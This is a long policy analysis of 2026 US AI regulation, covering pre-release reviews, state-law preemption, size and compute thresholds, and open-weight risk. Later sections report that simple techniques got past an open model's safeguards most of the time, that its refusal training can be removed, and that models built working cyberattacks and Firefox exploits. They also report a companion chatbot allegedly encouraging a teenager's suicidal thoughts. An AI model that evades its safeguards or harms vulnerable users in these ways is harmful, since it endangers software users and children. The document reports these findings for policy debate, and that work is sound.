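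On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. A developer may submit a model that is nearly ready for launch. The government can then examine it for up to 30 days, during which the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

Trump's AI framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. It doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks." It also rules out any reading that would restrict an open model after its release.

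The exemption has limited value because the review is voluntary. Officials also seemed likely to leave out companies with less advanced systems, so most startups would have had nothing to submit anyway. The exemption matters mainly to developers of very strong open models. These include Nvidia in the United States, which sent staff to the meetings, and Moonshot and Alibaba abroad.

The Chinese companies probably would not have submitted their models to the US government anyway. Still, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give them a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If he is right, officials had come to share the startups' view that a closed oligopoly was the greater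 threat.

The exemption fits poorly with the purpose of a review before release. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), so an early review would be more useful for a strong open model than for an equally capable closed one.

Officials may not have decided whether to extend the review to open-weight models. They told industry representatives at the meeting that they were considering it, Mitchell reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

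### The complaint that the framework is secret

The White House did not publish the framework. Companies not invited to the meeting did not know what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The order also lets the government classify the tests it uses to decide which models are covered.

Smaller and open-source labs had already complained that safety rules cost too much, but now they had a further objection. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports their fear that customers would come to prefer closed models with the government's approval. A bank choosing between two models, for example, might well trust the one that federal experts had examined. Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for examination.

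Lighter rules therefore don't always favour small firms. An exemption can also protect incumbents, since a voluntary check that only the largest companies can pass works partly as an advertisement for them. The complaint about access is also stronger than the one about costs, because a laboratory cannot decide whether a review is worth having if it is not allowed to read the terms. The government could address most of this complaint by publishing the framework and letting any developer apply.

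People outside the industry also criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies can read would not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, wanted a civilian agency to run the oversight in public.

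### Chinese models at the end of 2026

Startups could still use Chinese open models legally in December 2026. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List in response to the distillation claims. She described a mix of limits on government purchasing, technical defences by American companies and support for American open models. Anthropic, for example, stopped customers from editing conversation history, a technique that helps distillers extract a model's reasoning.

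An Entity List entry might not have cut startups off anyway. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on the list and has continued to publish weights that anyone can download.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a new rule that limits sales of advanced American chips to independent data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

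The rule leaves startups free to download Chinese models, but fewer good ones may be available. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the government and American AI companies are both closing off methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. A startup that depends on a steady supply of cheap models could lose much of what it defended in July, even without a ban.

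The strongest official case against the startups came from Congress. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, in which they compared Chinese models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Small rural carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it and build it into another product under a new name.

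They also warned that the low prices might not last. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. This is a serious objection to the startups, who in their letters treated Washington as the main threat to their supply.

Yet the committees conceded the startups' central factual claim, finding that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. Their first recommendation is to build one, which would give the startups nearly everything they asked for. They also recommend tracking which models companies use, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit distillation.

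The investigation also offers evidence about who benefits from keeping Chinese models legal. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, none of which is a very small company. They found that American companies of every size, from startups to the Fortune 500, were adopting Chinese models for their low cost.

### Open weights in the September accord

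On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

- internal monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
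- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. As Mascellino describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it makes no exception for open weights, unlike the August framework. Nvidia and Meta, which have published model weights, signed the same terms as Anthropic, which has not. The commitments will be harder to apply to an open model, because its developer can monitor training but not the copies that other people run.

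The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". In early December Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. The accord places no duties on startups, but according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows that its measures might one day become law. Six large companies were again agreeing on standards without startups, three years after the White House commitments that Matt Perault complained about and under a president much friendlier to the startups' cause.

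### The argument about fifty sets of state rules

Startups and their investors want Washington to do more on only one subject, which is preempting state AI laws. A startup sells its software over the internet, so it can have customers in every state from its first week. If each state writes its own AI law, a company with ten employees has to follow all of them, whereas under a single federal rule it would have one set of legal costs.

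Most of the largest developers also want state laws overridden, as does the super PAC Leading the Future, so it is worth checking which firms each proposal would help.

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Attorneys general from both parties objected. Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

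Trump tried another route in December 2025 with an executive order that the title of a White House fact sheet presented as a national policy framework (The American Presidency Project). The first problem the order lists is that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". It set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money.

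The startups had persuaded the president to adopt their argument, or at least he found it useful. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress can override one directly, and a lawsuit must rely on an existing federal law or constitutional rule. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its audit law the following summer.

### The Great American AI Act

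The next attempt offered states' defenders something in return. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about the use or deployment of AI.

In exchange, the draft would write into federal law many of the duties in California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire a licensed independent auditor every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. They could face fines of up to $1 million per day for each violation.

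The federal draft has one real exemption for smaller frontier developers. It would cover only those with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the light duties in the state laws apply regardless of revenue. A rich laboratory that trained a frontier model before it had much to sell, as Safe Superintelligence might, would not have to publish even the short report that California requires. Few other companies could use the exemption, because hardly any with less than $50 million in revenue can pay for the computing needed to train a frontier model.

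For ordinary startups, the question is which state laws would disappear.

| State law | Does it bind a typical startup? | What the June 2026 draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | Replace them with similar federal duties |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Yes, if it develops generative AI | Override it |
| California's SB 942, on labelling AI-generated content | Yes, if the public can use its generator, since the 2026 amendments | Override the part on watermarks |
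| Colorado's SB 26-189, on decisions about jobs and loans | Yes, if it sells or uses such a system | Probably leave it alone |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an accompanying document from Trahan's office named the two California transparency laws and the frontier laws. The judgement about Colorado follows from the draft's exception for laws on use.

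Critics reply that the state frontier laws already exempt nearly all small firms. The reply is strong here, because the supposed patchwork is three similar laws that a startup can ignore. The companies that would save money by following one law instead of three are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

The reply doesn't work for California's two transparency laws, which do apply to small developers of generative AI, so those developers would gain something if Congress overrode the laws. But most AI startups build on other people's models, and their hardest problem is that laws about hiring, lending or chatbots differ from state to state. The moratorium that failed 99 to 1 would have covered many of those laws, while the June draft, which had a better chance of passing, would mostly not cover them.

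The boundary between development and use could even create new costs for small firms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that some laws regulate a product but would require a company to change how it trains or tests a model. A startup that fine-tunes a model for a medical chatbot might need a lawyer to work out which state duties still applied.

Opponents of the draft had other reasons too. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would prevent states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it overrides. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan helped write it. By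 August she was promoting another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have a civilian body oversee frontier AI.

### The Senate draft of September 2026

Senate negotiators then started on a bill that was much stricter on the largest developers. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, as Stan explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

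The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They wanted the bill to apply only to the most advanced models, which Reuters identified with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A startup would again be exempt, this time because its model is not among the most advanced.

A test based on a model's ability may suit a small company better than a revenue threshold, since the company would not lose its exemption by becoming successful. It is riskier for open-weight developers, because it could cover a strong open model whatever its maker's revenue. A power to block releases is also close to the licensing that Andreessen Horowitz and open-source groups campaigned against in 2023. Nothing published by mid-September shows whether the bill would treat open weights separately.

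By December 2026, Congress had still not overridden state AI laws. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' gains in the November elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Klobuchar's condition for any deal is that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. That condition would not burden startups that do not train frontier models. Their interest is in whether the deal also covers state laws on the use of AI.

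## Is a small company's AI less dangerous?

Most of the exemptions that small firms have won are based on the assumption that their AI is less dangerous. A company's size might indicate what its model can do, how many people the model affects, or what people use it for, but these don't always correspond. For example, a lender can use a weak model to decide who gets a loan, while a laboratory can have a very strong model with no customers.

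Legislators cannot read any of this off a company's accounts, so they use figures they can get, such as headcount, revenue and training compute.

| Measure | What the model can do | How many people it affects | What people use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Weak guide, because a small team can rent enormous computing power | Weak guide, because software can serve millions of people with few staff | No guide |
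| Revenue | Fair guide for companies that sell their models, poor for labs that live on investors' money | Fair guide, but misses free and loss-making products | No guide |
| Training compute | Best of the three for general models, but it gets worse with time | No guide | No guide |

The last column shows why the AI Act and Colorado's law list the uses they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's expert group, doubted that company size was a good basis for regulation and also advised against relying on training compute alone.

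### Strong models from companies with little revenue

Small firms mostly train weaker models, because training a frontier model costs more than nearly any of them can raise. The newest dangerous abilities have also appeared first at the largest developers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser that year, and wrote working attacks on them, some for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes the index.

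A company's revenue matters less than its money for computing, which investors often supply long before customers do. Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion without a product to sell. xAI's own sales in 2025 were reportedly a few hundred million dollars, but outside estimates put the computing used to train its Grok 4 model well above 10^26 operations. California counts xAI as a large developer only because the law includes the revenue of affiliated companies and Elon Musk had merged xAI with his social network X.

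Small Chinese companies have also built highly capable models. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, is one of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, which selects mainly for highly capable models. Its 2024 revenue was about $43 million, less than a tenth of the $500 million threshold that American states use. MiniMax had about $30 million. Moonshot was three years old and had a few hundred staff when its Kimi K3 beat the leading American models on coding tests in July 2026.

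### What training compute measures

Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a 2025 position paper, sorts them into those who support well-designed thresholds, those who would avoid thresholds as a poor proxy for risk, and those who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

Efficiency gains are one reason a small company's AI may not be less dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, better optimisation and new model designs all raise a model's abilities without more compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two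 years, since a tenfold drop is about 3.3 halvings.

A fixed threshold therefore covers models that are no longer remarkable as companies' budgets grow, and it misses dangerous models that efficient companies train below it. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second. A legislator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise it over time, and one who wants to cover every model able to help with a particular weapon should lower it. It is unclear which of these goals the laws are meant to serve.

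Distillation makes the second problem worse, because the cheaper model takes on abilities that somebody else paid to develop. New York removed the clause that would have covered some distilled models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which supports the thresholds, treats such techniques as loopholes that lawmakers should close. Some abilities transfer less well than others, though, because a model that refuses questions about weapons gives a distiller few answers about weapons to copy.

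Compute is also a bad way to compare different types of model, as the California experts noted. President Biden's 2023 order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In 2024 the startup EvolutionaryScale used about ten times that amount to train ESM3, a model for designing proteins. The state frontier laws would not cover ESM3 because it is far below 10^26 operations and is not a general model. Nobody has shown that ESM3 is dangerous, but the company left data on viruses and some toxins out of the version it published, so it evidently considered the possibility. Specialised models like this one are the best support for Newsom's claim that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one.

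### Character.AI

The premise that small firms affect fewer people is more clearly false. Character.AI let people create and talk to chatbots that play characters. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in 2023 that valued the company at $1 billion. According to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*, the company had 20 million monthly users and 70 staff, or about 285,000 users per employee, and projected yearly revenue of $50 million.

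In 2024 the family of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and two days later a large group of state attorneys general told the court that any buyer would have to deal with unresolved safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a summary of that filing, gives the company's count of more than 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18, out of 21.6 million. The attorneys general think the true number of minors was higher, because the company didn't check ages properly.

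Few of the main AI laws would have applied to the company.

| Law | Did it cover Character.AI? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | No | No known training run above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | No | No known training run above 10^26 operations |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from 2027 | No | A conversation is not a decision about a job, a loan or another listed matter |
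| EU AI Act | Partly | Bans AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of children in ways likely to cause significant harm; makes chatbots disclose that they are machines |
| California's SB 243, from 2026 | Yes | Covers companion chatbots, whatever the operator's size |
| State consumer-protection and privacy law | Yes | Covers almost any business that deals with the public |

The frontier laws' revenue threshold made no difference here because the compute threshold had already excluded Character.AI. The company's best month brought in $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites Koebler's reporting, so even twelve such months would have come to about an eighth of the $500 million revenue threshold. By 2026 the company had largely stopped developing its own models and was adapting open-weight ones, which takes far less compute but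 did not make its service less risky for a teenager.

The EU's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities applies to all companies, but the maximum fine depends on their size. If Character.AI counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise, as its staff and revenue suggest, its maximum fine would have been 7% of turnover, or about $3.5 million. The company was spending $10 million a month on computing in 2025, so the fine would have equalled about ten days of that spending.

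Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit against an AI chatbot company in January 2026. The suit relied on consumer-protection, privacy and related laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Pennsylvania's medical board took action in May over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. Andreessen Horowitz would rather see existing law enforced than new law added, and existing law did reach a small company that no frontier law covered.

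But it reached the company late. Kentucky sued more than a year after the boy's family did. The attorneys general wanted a buyer to check ages by a better method than asking for a birthdate, restrict minors' open-ended chats, add safeguards for users in crisis and remove characters that pose as therapists or doctors. They wanted firm conditions because the company had limited minors' chats voluntarily, and a new owner could drop the limits. A law could have required all of this from the start, and California's SB 243 now requires some of it, including a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

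A threshold based on the number of users, like the one California removed from its AI Transparency Act, would have covered Character.AI. According to the NeurIPS position paper, usage figures can track risk well but are hard to collect. They also come too late for a new product's first users. Any size threshold is a poor fit for child safety, because a companion chatbot with 5,000 users could harm a 14-year-old just as badly as one with 20 million.

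The bankruptcy also does not show that safety rules killed a startup. Chief executive Colin Adams partly blamed legal costs and regulators. But the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026, and in August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler reports that the company itself called the business unsustainable even without the legal problems.

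### Small employers and lenders

A small employer or lender that uses an automated tool affects fewer people than a large one, but each person it wrongly rejects loses just as much. Suppose a CV-screening program wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. An employer with 200 qualified applicants a year would wrongly reject 10 of them, and one with 20,000 would wrongly reject 1,000. This difference in total harm gives legislators a reason to start with larger employers, which is the logic of regulatory tiering.

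Adding up harm by employer can also mislead, because small employers tend to buy the same few hiring programs. If a thousand of them used one faulty program and each turned away ten people because of it, 10,000 people would be turned away, but each employer would fall below any sensible threshold. So it is best to require testing from the company that sells the program, even if that company is small. Colorado's 2024 law roughly followed this pattern by giving relief to small deployers but not to small developers.

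Headcount is an especially poor measure for lenders. A traditional lender needs people to read applications, so its staff numbers give some idea of how many applicants it judges. But a lender with a dozen employees and an automated scoring model could decide tens of thousands of applications a year.

Colorado's replacement law dropped that relief, though its duty to offer human review still varies with a firm's resources. The reviewer must be trained and must not simply accept the system's output (Alston & Bird, 2026). Meeting these requirements will be harder for a shop with one manager than for a bank. Applicants can also ask for the names of the system and its developer, which could help people rejected by many small firms discover that the same program was responsible. Developers must tell deployers about the system's known limitations and the kinds of data they used to train it.

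### Safety practices at smaller developers

People who defend lighter duties sometimes say that a small company needs less formal process. In a laboratory of twenty people, everyone knows what the others are doing and can hear about a problem quickly. That is a fair reason to excuse a small firm from committees and reporting lines, but a poor one to excuse it from testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because that testing depends on expertise. Small firms are also less likely to have anyone independent of the product team to check the results.

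In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies that twelve companies had published after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They rated each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They read only the policies themselves, partly because counting all of a company's publications could have favoured larger firms.

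The Future of Life Institute's index uses more kinds of evidence. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, based on public documents, test results and a company survey. Grades range from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

| Developer | Safety policy, December 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall practice, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 |
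| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | None published | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None published | 0.87 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | None published | 0.47 |
| Mistral | None published | 0.33 |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |

The smaller developers did badly in both. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, scored well below the median of 18%. Cohere left the risk of models that act or copy themselves beyond human control out of its policy because it considers the research on that risk immature. Six other companies had made the Seoul pledge but published nothing. Five were startups, including Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai. The index found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the most serious risks.

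Size doesn't explain all of this. Microsoft and Amazon are far richer than Anthropic, but they scored 18% for their policies. Alibaba did no better than Z.ai, and xAI failed despite having one of the world's richest owners. Anthropic had only a few hundred staff when it published its first safety policy in 2023, so a small lab can write one if it wants to.

Both assessments also measure disclosure at least as much as safety. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a policy contained a commitment, but could not tell whether the commitment was any good or whether the company kept it. All five companies that answered the index's survey finished above the four that did not. A small lab with careful engineers and no policy staff would look careless in both assessments. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules, and one of its graders runs Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored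 SB 53. Still, neither assessment shows any sign that small labs manage these risks well in some less formal way.

The scores may change quickly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Z.ai 0.62, DeepSeek 0.37 and xAI 1.23. Within a year, the two Chinese labs' scores had risen slightly and xAI's had fallen by nearly half. The institute added indicators and a new grader in the meantime, so the smaller changes may mean little.

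Small firms also have less to fear from the courts, because a company can lose no more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and showed that a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. This weakens the case for relying on lawsuits instead of rules. Character.AI's bankruptcy means the families who sued it must compete with its other creditors for payment, while Google would have to pay such a claim in full.

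### The best case for size thresholds

Regulators have to be able to apply a threshold before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. Compute works well for this because a developer can estimate it before training starts, the methods for counting it are fairly settled, and the company that runs the computing cluster can check the figure. Revenue appears in accounts that an auditor has often already examined. If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, every developer would have to run tests to find out whether it was covered, and startups would bear the cost that the exemption is meant to spare them.

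*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems properly. It adds that the quality of the proxy matters less when the legal requirement is light. Little is lost if the developer of a harmless model has to register with the government, but a ban on releasing certain models would need a much better test.

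The paper's argument excuses a law for covering too many companies, but not for leaving out a company whose model may be as strong as Google's, as a revenue threshold can. The threshold is defensible for now because very few developers are above 10^26 operations and below $500 million in revenue. More than 200 models are expected to be above the compute line by 2030, so many more developers could fall into that gap. Giving an agency the power to add a particular developer to the list, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, would be better than lowering the revenue threshold, which would also cover companies whose models aren't dangerous.

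Size thresholds suit disasters that need abilities no earlier model had, such as expert help with a new weapon or a large cyberattack that runs without human direction. The biggest developers build models with these abilities first, so a law that covers half a dozen companies can cover most of the danger when it appears. It covers less as cheaper models catch up. The thresholds don't help against a specialised biological model, a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself or a program that rejects qualified applicants. Those harms depend on what the AI is for, so a law has to name the use to cover them.

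## Do open-weight models carry less risk than closed ones?

Lawmakers and officials have treated open-weight models more leniently than closed ones, often regardless of the size of the company behind them. Open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and people who defend the lenient treatment sometimes say they are too weak to be dangerous. But by late 2026 the gap was only a few months, and an open model is easier to misuse than a closed model of the same ability. How much that matters depends on the kind of misuse.

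### How to measure marginal risk

Almost any useful tool helps some criminals, so asking whether someone could misuse a model isn't very informative. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for estimating the marginal risk of a release. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but others worked at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all had an interest in the answer.

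Their method has six steps. One of their examples was the use of AI to find flaws in software:

1. *Name the threat.* The analyst says who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here, lone hackers, small groups and governments search programs for flaws they can attack.
2. *Describe the risk without open models.* Attackers have long used automatic tools for this. They also have a natural advantage, since they need one flaw and the defender has to close them all.
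3. *Describe the existing defences.* Companies run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. *Look for evidence that open models add risk.* In early 2024 the authors knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. A closed developer can watch its users, but it may not be able to tell a criminal's search from a security team's.
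5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond.* They could use language models too, and Google already used them to explain what suspicious files do.
6. *State the assumptions.* The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the same method led them to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and people had already done so. They also found that six of seven published studies of misuse had left steps out, so the six could not show that open models had added any risk.

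The authors acknowledge that the method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What changed in cybersecurity

Step 4 is now out of date. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could build a complete, working cyberattack by itself, so in April 2026 the company gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this model could also build such attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

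Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but groups without that interest found much the same ability. Mozilla publishes the code for its Firefox browser's security fixes before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from those fixes to the flaws. It built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each. A user who just opened the attacker's web page could have lost files and saved passwords. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks and that the model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

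The Firefox experiment also weakens the assumption that better tools will keep defenders ahead of attackers. Mozilla had already found and fixed these flaws, so shipping the fixes sooner would have protected its users, but a stronger model for finding flaws would not have.

These experiments show what an open model can do, but not whether open models have caused harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and that more than a month later there was little public evidence of much change. At the end of October, after a wave of serious flaws in widely used software that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this but added, "I'm nervous about it." His best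 argument is that an exploit is only one stage of an attack, because the attacker still has to lead victims to the page. A rise in disclosed flaws also doesn't show that criminals used open models, since defenders were searching with AI too. The reasons given in 2024 for considering the marginal risk in cybersecurity low therefore no longer hold, but nobody has measured how much additional damage open models have caused.

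### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

The dispute over SB 1047's shutdown clause arose because developers cannot take back weights that other people have downloaded. They also can't monitor how people use those copies, though a cloud service that hosts the model could do some monitoring. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

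Users can get around the safeguards on closed models too, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw it discovers for every user at once.

Open-weight models also have real benefits. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers without sending patients' or customers' data to anyone, or worrying that the supplier will change or retire the model. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Outsiders can also examine an open model without asking its developer, though the weights alone leave a lot hidden. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition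 of open-source AI requires.

Price competition is the benefit the startups care about most. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a common index of ability, at 60% of the price. But the low prices that keep startups in business also make cyberattacks cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on cyber tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for the closed model that AISI compared it with.

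### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from an American company, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025, so open models have been close for a while.

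Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than they do in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the general lag at four months in May 2026. In October, Epoch AI's Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Two governments have also measured the cybersecurity lag, through AISI in July 2026 and through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's unit for testing AI, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

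| Who measured it | Open model | General ability | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May and October 2026 | Leading open models; GLM-5.3 for cybersecurity | 4 months on average | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Not measured | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months | Not measured |

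CAISI's result goes against the usual pattern, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general. The size of the gap also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train for a test they can see. CAISI found something similar. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.7 or 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

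All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders could test, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The risk of misuse, however, depends on which models people can obtain.

A six-month lag behind the best closed models is a poor reason to treat open models as harmless. A model that can write a working attack on a browser can do so whether or not a better model exists. If the best closed model gains a dangerous ability in April, an open one will probably have it by autumn, without the closed developer's monitoring. The argument that open models are too weak to be dangerous therefore holds for any given ability only until they catch up.

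The lag does give defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools, as AISI points out. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and a shorter one in 2026, which leaves less time to patch. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open models has made it pointless to debate access to closed ones. He is right that restricting Mythos could not keep its abilities scarce for long, but the defenders who had it first found thousands of flaws during those months.

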